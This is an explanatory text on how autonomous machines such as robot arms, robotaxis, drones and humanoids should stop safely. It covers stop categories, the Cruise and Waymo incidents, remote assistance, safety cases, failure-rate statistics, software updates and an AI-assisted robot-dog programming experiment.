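The fallback controller of a run-time monitor usually just stops the machine. If a packing arm stops against a worker, a colleague can push it away or call for help. A machine that works alone stays as it stopped until someone arrives, which may take hours. Its designers have to decide beforehand how and where it should stop and what it should do while it waits. If they choose poorly, a robot can end up lying on a child, or a row of stopped cars can block an ambulance.

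### Cutting power, braking and holding position

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

- A *category 0* stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. It needs very little equipment, so an intruder can't easily prevent it if the switch has its own wiring. But a machine without mechanical brakes will coast, and an arm may swing off its planned path because each joint slows at its own rate.
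- A *category 1* stop uses the motors to brake and then cuts their power. The machine stays on its path while it slows, but only if the controller still works. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the controller has finished.
- A *category 2* stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the motors powered to hold it there. Work can resume quickly, but so can a dangerous movement if the software is faulty or hijacked.

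Suppose a robot arm is holding a gearbox above a bench when a worker leans in. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the arm keeps holding the gearbox and can resume when she steps back. But if an intruder controls the arm's software, she is safe only if a separate monitor cuts the power as soon as a joint moves. A category 0 stop removes that danger by cutting the power immediately, but the arm may then drop the gearbox on her hands. A gripper that a spring holds closed when the power fails would prevent the drop, and it costs less than a better monitor.

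### The minimal risk condition

When a machine can't continue its task safely, it should reach a stable state called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, uses the term for road vehicles. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. Which state is suitable depends on the machine.

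| Machine | If the motors lose power | A suitable minimal risk condition | When that condition is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Brakes lock the joints | Stationary, motors off | The arm is pinning someone |
| Driverless car | It coasts, perhaps to a halt in a traffic lane | Parked out of traffic with its hazard lights on | Someone is under the car |
| Drone in flight | It falls | On the ground with its rotors off | There is a crowd or a road below |
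| Two-legged robot | It falls over | Sitting or kneeling, then motors off | It is on a staircase or carrying a hot pan |

Only the factory arm can reach this state just by switching off. The others have to keep sensing and controlling their movement for a while after something has gone wrong. Their designers therefore need to reserve enough battery charge for the last manoeuvre and include a backup controller that can carry it out. For example, a drone that takes 40 seconds to descend can't complete a controlled landing with only 30 seconds of charge left.

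### A robot that falls when it stops

The Unitree G1, the small humanoid in Fraunhofer IPA's collision tests, weighs 35 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres in a fall, it releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 206 joules. That is three times the kinetic energy of the loaded delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second, and almost 12 times that of the G1 walking at 1 metre per second. A one-kilogram drone that lost power 21 metres up would release the same amount, though air resistance would absorb some of it.

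The energy alone doesn't determine the force on a person, because the floor and the robot's own joints absorb part of it. Speed gives a better idea of the danger. If the G1 toppled like a stiff pole, its head would land at about 6 metres per second. A fall from a five-degree lean would take about 1.1 seconds. An adult who was watching could probably step clear in that time, but a toddler couldn't.

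In a planned stop, the robot can crouch before the power is cut. If its centre of mass then has only 0.2 metres left to fall, cutting the power releases 69 joules instead of 206. But crouching takes time, and it depends on balance software for which Siemens' engineers had no established failure rate. A robot that suddenly loses power cannot crouch. Designers can prepare for that by adding a small reserve battery, or joints that resist movement when unpowered, so that the robot sinks instead of dropping.

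Existing standards leave a gap for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, as a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, explains. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the main industrial robot standard doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard doesn't cover factories. ISO is therefore writing ISO 25785-1, which covers two-legged and four-legged robots as well as machines that balance on wheels.

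A standards committee has chosen to group robots by whether they can fall over when they lose power, instead of by whether they are humanoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, the American automation trade association, said in a talk that the industry can't easily agree on what a humanoid is because arms, legs and wheels vary so much, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part in the project, which was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028.

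ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so the text can still change considerably. It will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It will not cover a humanoid that helps in a home kitchen, although a fall there is more likely to injure a child or a frail person. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular jobs.

### The Cruise collision

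On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed the report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the report and the analysis. The times below start when the taxi hit the pedestrian.

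| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
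| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The taxi's sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the impact. After the Nissan struck her, the software classified her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without recognising it as a person.

It then got her position wrong. The collision software located impacts using tracking data from just before contact, and the lidar sensors it relied on could then detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side collision it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane.

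The taxi was already in that lane, but it moved anyway because its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. Exponent treats the false detection of a side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, correcting either error would apparently have kept the taxi still.

Better recognition of pedestrians might not have prevented the second movement, because after a collision Cruise's software already treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. It needed the pedestrian's location. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't track them.

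The taxi eventually stopped because of a check for mechanical faults. Her body was holding back a wheel, and the software classified the mismatch in wheel rotation as a loss of driving ability. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Cruise designed its cars to stop sooner the more driving ability they lost. With a moderate fault, a car pulled over and parked. With more serious faults, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, or braked quickly in its lane.

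Exponent thinks the first impact may have been unavoidable, while Koopman stresses that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. They agree about the second movement. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona. The taxi sent them a three-second video within seconds of the impact, and within about five seconds they were connected to its cameras and microphones. By then it was already pulling over. According to interview notes in Cruise's filing, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over.

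Koopman infers that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish that, because neither remark mentions a person under the moving taxi. Quinn Emanuel couldn't determine this either, since one operator declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

Even an operator who understood the situation at once could have done little. If she had connected five seconds after the impact and taken another 1.5 seconds to order a stop, only 2.3 seconds of movement would have been left. Remote staff can prevent this kind of injury only if the car waits for them before it moves. This taxi waited 0.05 seconds, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least their approval to move.

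The next day, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Executives decided the data didn't justify it, and the chief executive reportedly called the collision an extremely rare "edge case". According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise filed a recall on 7 November for software in 950 vehicles. The recall notice describes cars that might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". The rarity of the accident was a weak reason to keep driving, because every car with that software would have failed in the same way in the same situation.

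### Cars that stayed where they were

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from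 the 7,000 crossings.

Stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that staff may have to free certain cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult when the software and remote helpers deal with each car separately.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city for a different reason, which police called a "system malfunction". Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Police reported no injuries.

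In the Cruise collision, the car should have stayed still, but in San Francisco's power cut and in Wuhan, staying still created the danger. Neither "always pull over" nor "always stop at once" fits all three cases. A better rule would keep a car in place if it has touched something it can't identify, until a person has checked, and have a car that has touched nothing clear the road if it still can. This would have kept the Cruise taxi where it was and moved most of the others, though it couldn't have helped a car in Wuhan whose driving system had failed completely.

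Under this rule, anyone could immobilise a car by throwing a bottle at it, and a car that hit a plastic crate on a railway crossing would wait there for advice when it should drive clear. Designers could use the map to exempt such places, but maps can be wrong, as the Cruise taxi's was about the edge of its own lane. The rule still seems right for ordinary streets, because blocking a lane usually does less harm than dragging someone.

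### What remote helpers can do

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, a person answers queries from the car or suggests a route while the car drives itself. In 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compared the practice of seven American companies. Nearly all said that their staff only assist. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) per hour. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car forward at about 3 kilometres per hour to leave a traffic lane, but had done so only in training.

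Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is running. The helpers don't monitor the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

A power cut makes all the cars in the affected area request confirmation at once. Suppose that there are 800 cars, that each drives for two minutes before it needs another confirmation, and that a helper takes 30 seconds to give one. These three figures are invented. 70 helpers can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 5.7 minutes. It stands still for 3.7 of those minutes, so about 520 of the 800 cars are stationary at any moment. If the cars needed confirmation only every ten minutes, there would be fewer than 80 requests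 a minute and hardly any queue.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out and request human help less often. This also means fewer human checks, so the change is an improvement only if the cars handle those junctions well enough on their own. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because all seven companies asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

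### How much delay matters

Senator Edward J. Markey's office also asked the companies how long a signal takes to travel one way between a car and its remote helper. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the companies supplied the figures themselves.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
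| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

These delays are serious for remote driving. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres a second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a steering correction takes effect about 7 metres past the point where the camera recorded the problem, even if the helper reacts instantly. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

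When a remote helper advises a stationary car, her thinking time matters more than the network delay. Suppose she takes five seconds to study the picture and answer. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, but only 0.8 metres during half a second of network delay. A faster network wouldn't make her advice much more current, so the car has to check the road again just before it moves.

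The companies say that their cars do this and reject dangerous advice, but the check can fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. In the report, the senator asks whether network delay or the lack of an American driving licence played a part, but offers no evidence for either. The incident shows that a car may accept bad advice when the road looks clear but a child could still step out.

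### When the link is lost

Several companies told the senator's office that a car that can't reach a helper in time will often enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. This assumes the car can find a suitable place to stop without help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. An earthquake or flood could do the same, so cars may lose contact with their helpers when they need the most help.

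How a robot should respond to a lost link depends on what the link was for. A robot under remote control has to stop quickly, since nobody is steering it. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels 7.5 metres if it waits five seconds before treating the link as lost. A delivery robot that uses the link only to report its position can safely finish crossing the street and wait on the far pavement. If it stopped as soon as the signal dropped, any dead spot on a crossing would leave it standing in the road.

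A drone that loses its control link can hover, land where it is or fly back to its starting point. Hovering gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery. Landing at once is risky over a motorway. Flying back is often the best choice, but it usually depends on satellite navigation, and someone who is jamming the control link may also be jamming or imitating the satellite signals. A careful designer would load a few safe landing sites into the drone before take-off and give it a way to check its position without satellites.

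Engineers also have to decide what a machine does when it loses contact. If it keeps working until it receives a stop command, an attacker can prevent the stop by blocking the radio. Requiring a continuous permission signal avoids this, because the machine stops when the signal is lost. That is the better choice for a robot arm or a slow warehouse carrier, which can stop almost anywhere. With a fleet of cars, however, a jammer or a broken phone mast could strand them in traffic unless they were programmed to find somewhere to park when they lost the signal.

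### Who may give the order to stop

A stop command that anyone can send lets a stranger halt a whole fleet. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan were accidents, but they show roughly how much disruption an attacker could cause without making any car drive dangerously. Requiring a login to send the command would also keep bystanders from using it, as with the welding arm. The flaws in the Vision 60 let outsiders both trigger its emergency stop and shut out its operator.

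Much of this conflict disappears if stop commands that are easier to give affect fewer machines. Anyone standing next to a robot should be able to stop it. A command that stops hundreds of machines from a distance should require strong proof of identity and the agreement of two people. The same applies to legally required remote controls, such as the supervisory function in EU machinery law.

A fleet-wide order to stop also seldom needs to take effect at once. When Cruise's staff discussed grounding their cars, each car could have finished its trip and parked. If the order means "park safely within half an hour", a forged order costs the company money but doesn't strand passengers on a ring road, and staff have time to cancel it. Stopping every machine immediately makes sense mainly when someone has hijacked the fleet. The hijacked software may not carry out the order, so the order has to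 reach a separate safety controller.

### Stop buttons and battery switches

A stop button on the machine is the simplest protection for a bystander, provided she can find and reach it. Large machines therefore need buttons on several sides and near the ground. Each button should act through its own wiring, so that it still works if someone hijacks the software.

People will also press the button for fun. If that happens to each of 10,000 robots once a month, the company gets about 330 unnecessary stops a day. At ten minutes of remote checking per stop, that takes 55 staff hours a day. To reduce this work, the company may be tempted to hide the button or let the robot restart by itself after a minute. An automatic restart is dangerous because the person who pressed the button may still be pulling someone out from under the robot. A remote check through the robot's cameras is better, but it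 may miss someone right beside or under the robot. The Cruise taxi's lidar had a poor view of those areas.

On many battery-powered machines, the emergency stop button can open a contactor, a heavy switch that a spring pulls open when its holding current stops. This disconnects the battery from the motors even if all the software has crashed. The computer, lights and radio should have a separate supply that stays on, so that the machine can warn traffic, call for help and keep its records. The brakes should close when they lose current, or a robot on a slope will roll away.

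This kind of cut-off doesn't suit every machine. A two-legged robot would fall, possibly onto whoever pressed the button, so its button should make it kneel first, with a separate timer to cut the power a second or two later. A moving car may lose its power steering. A drone can use such a switch only on the ground, unless falling is the least harmful option left, for instance if it is over an empty field and flying out of control towards a crowd.

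A machine that stops with its systems running continues to drain its battery. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. In *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, Clark (2026) blames the holiday gridlock. Assuming a stationary car uses 3 kilowatts for its computers and air conditioning, 15 kilowatt-hours would last five hours. After that, the car can't move aside for a fire engine, even if a helper tells it to. A car waiting in a jam should therefore switch off what it doesn't need and leave the road while it still has enough charge to reach a parking space.

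## Proving safety when the machine keeps changing

A manufacturer can cap a robot's speed, fit a monitor and plan where the robot will stop, and still not know whether it is safe enough to operate without supervision. Tests can establish this only for the version tested. If the software changes every month, the robot in use soon differs from that version.

### A claim and what supports it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known standard for writing safety cases for autonomous vehicles is UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human will supervise the vehicle or step in. Older car standards deal with broken parts and with functions that fall short even when nothing breaks. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated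 Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), they are insufficient for highly automated cars, partly because learned software behaves probabilistically.

A much shortened safety case for the grocery robot might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million hours |
| Argument | It detects pedestrians in time to stop, and if it misses one, it is too slow and light to injure most people seriously |
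| Evidence | Brake tests on wet and dry paving, detector tests, measured collision forces, a log of known hazards |
| Conditions of use | Pavements in one town, no snow, slopes below 8%, at most 1.5 m/s |
| Indicator | How often the robot first detects a pedestrian less than 2 metres away |

If the company moves the robot to a hillier town, the brake tests no longer cover the slopes. If the robot starts delivering hot soup, the evidence is still correct but the safety argument has a gap, because a gentle collision can now scald someone.

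UL says that assessments under the standard emphasise whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A missing hazard is easier to spot in an orderly document, but a well-formed case can still contain weak tests, so an assessor's approval does not measure how safe the robot is.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), a company uses these to check fleet data for evidence against the safety case for as long as the product is in service. Suppose the case assumes that the robot detects a pedestrian too late in one of every 10,000 encounters. If 1,000 robots each pass 200 people a day, the company should see about 20 late detections daily. If wet leaves on the lenses raise the number to 60, the company can tell within a day that the assumption has failed, probably long before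 anyone is hurt.

### Thirty million hours

Injuries are much rarer than late detections, so measuring their rate takes far longer. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). This chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so N hours without a dangerous failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N per hour (the 3/N rule).

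Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, requires 30 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 3.4 years to reach that total running day and night, or more than ten years if each robot worked eight hours a day. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The test is also hard to pass. A robot whose true failure rate is exactly 1 per 10 million hours has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. One that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. A maker can therefore fail the test with a good robot, so it has a strong incentive to argue that the one failure didn't count.

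Simulation can supply millions of test hours cheaply, but those hours are evidence of safety only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failures. A simulated camera that never gets dirty provides no evidence about dirty cameras. Similarly, real operating hours provide no evidence about wet weather if all 1,000 robots spent them in a dry climate.

### What survives a software change

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument about a given system in a given environment. An update produces a different system. If the company releases new software every month, its 1,000 robots run for only about 730,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show that the failure rate is below about 4 per million hours, a limit 41 times the target. The company would need 41,000 robots to collect the required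 30 million hours in a month.

An update doesn't invalidate all the old evidence, because some of it doesn't depend on the software that changed. Measurements of the brakes, the padding and the battery switch remain valid. The proof of a separate monitor also remains valid, provided the update doesn't change the monitor, its sensors or its settings. Evidence about a pedestrian detector is no longer valid after retraining, even if the engineers only wanted it to recognise cyclists better, because changing a neural network's internal numbers can alter its response to any image.

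An unchanged component may also behave differently when a connected component changes. If the new detector reports pedestrians sooner but sometimes loses them briefly, the old planner may brake, speed up and brake again. Engineers therefore have to trace what each change can affect before they decide which tests to repeat.

A long operating record with the old version is weak evidence of whether the new one contains a mistake. Suppose one update in 100 adds a flaw that causes a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, and the old version just met the target of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Averaged over all updates, the new version's rate is 1.1 failures per million hours, 11 times the target, however many hours the old one ran.

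If 1,000 robots run the new version for 30 hours without a failure, the expected failure rate drops to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a serious flaw would probably have appeared. But if the company releases the update in June, the trial won't reveal a flaw that only snow triggers.

A company can also collect evidence about how well it makes updates. If 60 releases in a row have introduced no serious flaw, the 3/N rule puts the share of bad releases below 5%. This record is evidence about future releases only if they resemble the earlier ones, so it applies better to a small repair than to a new kind of neural network.

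### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest published record of machines working in public without a person on board to take over. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares these cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
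|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's crash data come from federally required reports and include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the human injury figure because drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

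The 95% figure implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small could be low by chance, and the long-run average could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report confirming that it was, so a late report could also raise the count.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the claim for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (uncertainty range 60 to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven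 little, its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. This result is stronger evidence than Waymo's own because the researchers chose a different method, though they still depended on Waymo for the mileage.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be injured in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect in reports from all American operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, against 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty cars therefore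 explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not the reduction in airbag crashes.

The operators also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model identify the striking vehicle from the written descriptions, it identified the driverless car in only 7 of the 26. Researchers who rely on these descriptions, as Teoh and colleagues did, may therefore adopt the operator's view. Counts of airbag deployments and injuries are less prone to this problem.

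### Safer than whom?

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate baseline but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The comparison is with ordinary traffic, not with a careful driver. Waymo cites an insurance claims study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that used recent cars as a stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of those cars, so having newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

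Professional drivers would be a better comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public data cover their crashes and mileage. A report from Hunter College in New York nevertheless put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at one and a half times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, disputes this and notes that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report can't establish which group has the higher rate.

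Nobody can yet say how Waymo's death rate compares with the national average, as the company acknowledges. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Even if no Waymo had been in a fatal crash, the 3/N rule would give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the national average. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that the company needs a billion miles. If it drove that far without a death, the limit would fall to about a quarter of the average.

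In about 2024, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to match the average driver. The fleet has since grown faster than that estimate assumed. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would reach a billion miles about three and a half years after June 2026. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator.

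### A flaw in every car

Mileage is also a poor measure of the risk from rare events that affect the whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, after Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles, an empty one drove onto a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the software could slow a car for standing water without stopping it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. The earlier miles hadn't revealed it because the cars had rarely met deep water on fast roads.

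For an event that affects every car at once, such as a bad update or an attack, each day of operation is one trial, however many cars are on the road. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years without a mass-injury event show only that such events happen less than about once every two years. Adding cars increases the mileage but doesn't produce evidence about these events any sooner, and it raises the number of people who could be hurt.

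The totals also combine every software version Waymo has used. Waymo says that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. The consistent results across five cities and many releases are reasonable evidence that its update process usually works. They don't show that the version now on the road is as safe as the average, and they cover only surface streets.

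Traffic violations give earlier warning than crashes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December 2025 the Austin school district knew of 20 cases in which a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of these would appear in a count of injuries unless a child had stepped out and been hurt. In a safety case, they would be direct evidence against the claim that the car stops for school buses.

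There is even less evidence about other machines. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied, and other operators publish little or no mileage. Waymo has hardly driven in snow. For humanoid robots, outsiders have no count of working hours and no human benchmark, only scattered incidents and allegations. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025. It also mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that the company's robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

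### Updates over the air

Waymo said it had repaired the school bus problem by 17 November 2025, but the district recorded another violation after that. A year later, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that regulators were investigating whether the repair had failed, and that most of the violations they were examining had happened after the repair. An update that repairs a flaw therefore needs its own evidence of safety, just like one that adds a feature.

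Makers can first run new software in shadow mode, where it receives live sensor data and calculates commands while the old version drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagree. The new version puts nobody at risk during this test, but it is tested only in situations that the old one gets into. If the new version would edge forward at a crossing, shadow mode can't show how pedestrians would respond.

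The next step is a staged release. The table applies the 3/N rule to each stage separately for a fleet of 10,000 robots that run day and night.

| Robots with the new version | Time without a failure | Hours collected | Failure rate shown to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 day | 240 | 1 in 80 hours |
| 100 | 1 week | 16,800 | 1 in 5,600 hours |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 672,000 | 1 in 224,000 hours |
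| 10,000 | 18 weeks | 30.2 million | 1 in 10 million hours |

The early stages catch gross mistakes while few people are exposed to them. Only the full fleet can show that the target is met, so the last test always involves the public. A company that releases new software every four weeks replaces each version before this test is complete.

If an update goes wrong, the maker can return the robots to the previous version (rollback). This conflicts with the rule that robots should reject old software because it may contain known security flaws. The maker can avoid the conflict by signing the old program again as a new release, but must then decide whether the safety fault or the security flaw is more dangerous. The robot should switch versions at its charging station, not while crossing a road.

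Narrowing the conditions of use is often quicker than repairing the software. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones. By November the cars had returned to freeways, more of them had entered construction zones, and California had barred them from its freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from driving in closed lanes. The restriction worked while it lasted, but Waymo evidently lifted it without enough evidence that the cars could recognise a closed lane.

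### Learning on the job

A robot that learns in use weakens the evidence in another way. The operating hours of 1,000 robots can be added together if they all run identical software, but robots that learn separately gradually come to behave differently. After 3.4 years, each has only about 30,000 hours of its own. That is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per hour, a limit a thousand times weaker than the combined hours would support. However, a mistake that one robot learns doesn't automatically spread to the others.

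The simplest engineering answer is to freeze the model while the robots are in use. The robots record what happens, the maker trains a new model on the recordings, and engineers test it before sending it out as an ordinary update. This makes learning slow, so a robot that keeps bumping into a new doorstep will go on doing so until the next release.

Another answer is to agree in advance how far the robot may change itself. Suppose tests show that a delivery robot can brake at between 1 and 2 metres per second squared, depending on the paving. The planner may learn any value in that range and use it to drive smoothly, but the monitor always uses the lowest value, 1. At 1.5 metres per second, the monitor allows 1.13 metres for stopping, whatever the robot has learned. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices agree planned changes with it in advance.

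Limits like this work well for a single number with a physical meaning. A neural network has millions of internal numbers, and nobody can say which ranges are safe. The robot could instead test each new version of its network on a fixed set of recorded scenes and keep only the versions that pass. But repeated attempts weaken such a test. If a dangerous version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the robot tries a new dangerous version every night, at least one has a 95% chance of passing within 60 nights. The maker needs scenes that the robot hasn't seen and a limit on the number of attempts.

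### A robot dog programmed by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with control code written by AI. In August 2025 the company asked eight employees with little robotics experience to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. One team of four had help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other did not. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Neither team got a robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

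The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser was close enough to grab the robot and switch it off before it hit anyone. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the people's arithmetic, although Claude had written most of the program. A monitor that compared the planned path with the lidar readings would have stopped the robot regardless of who had made the mistake.

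*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but controlled the push poorly.

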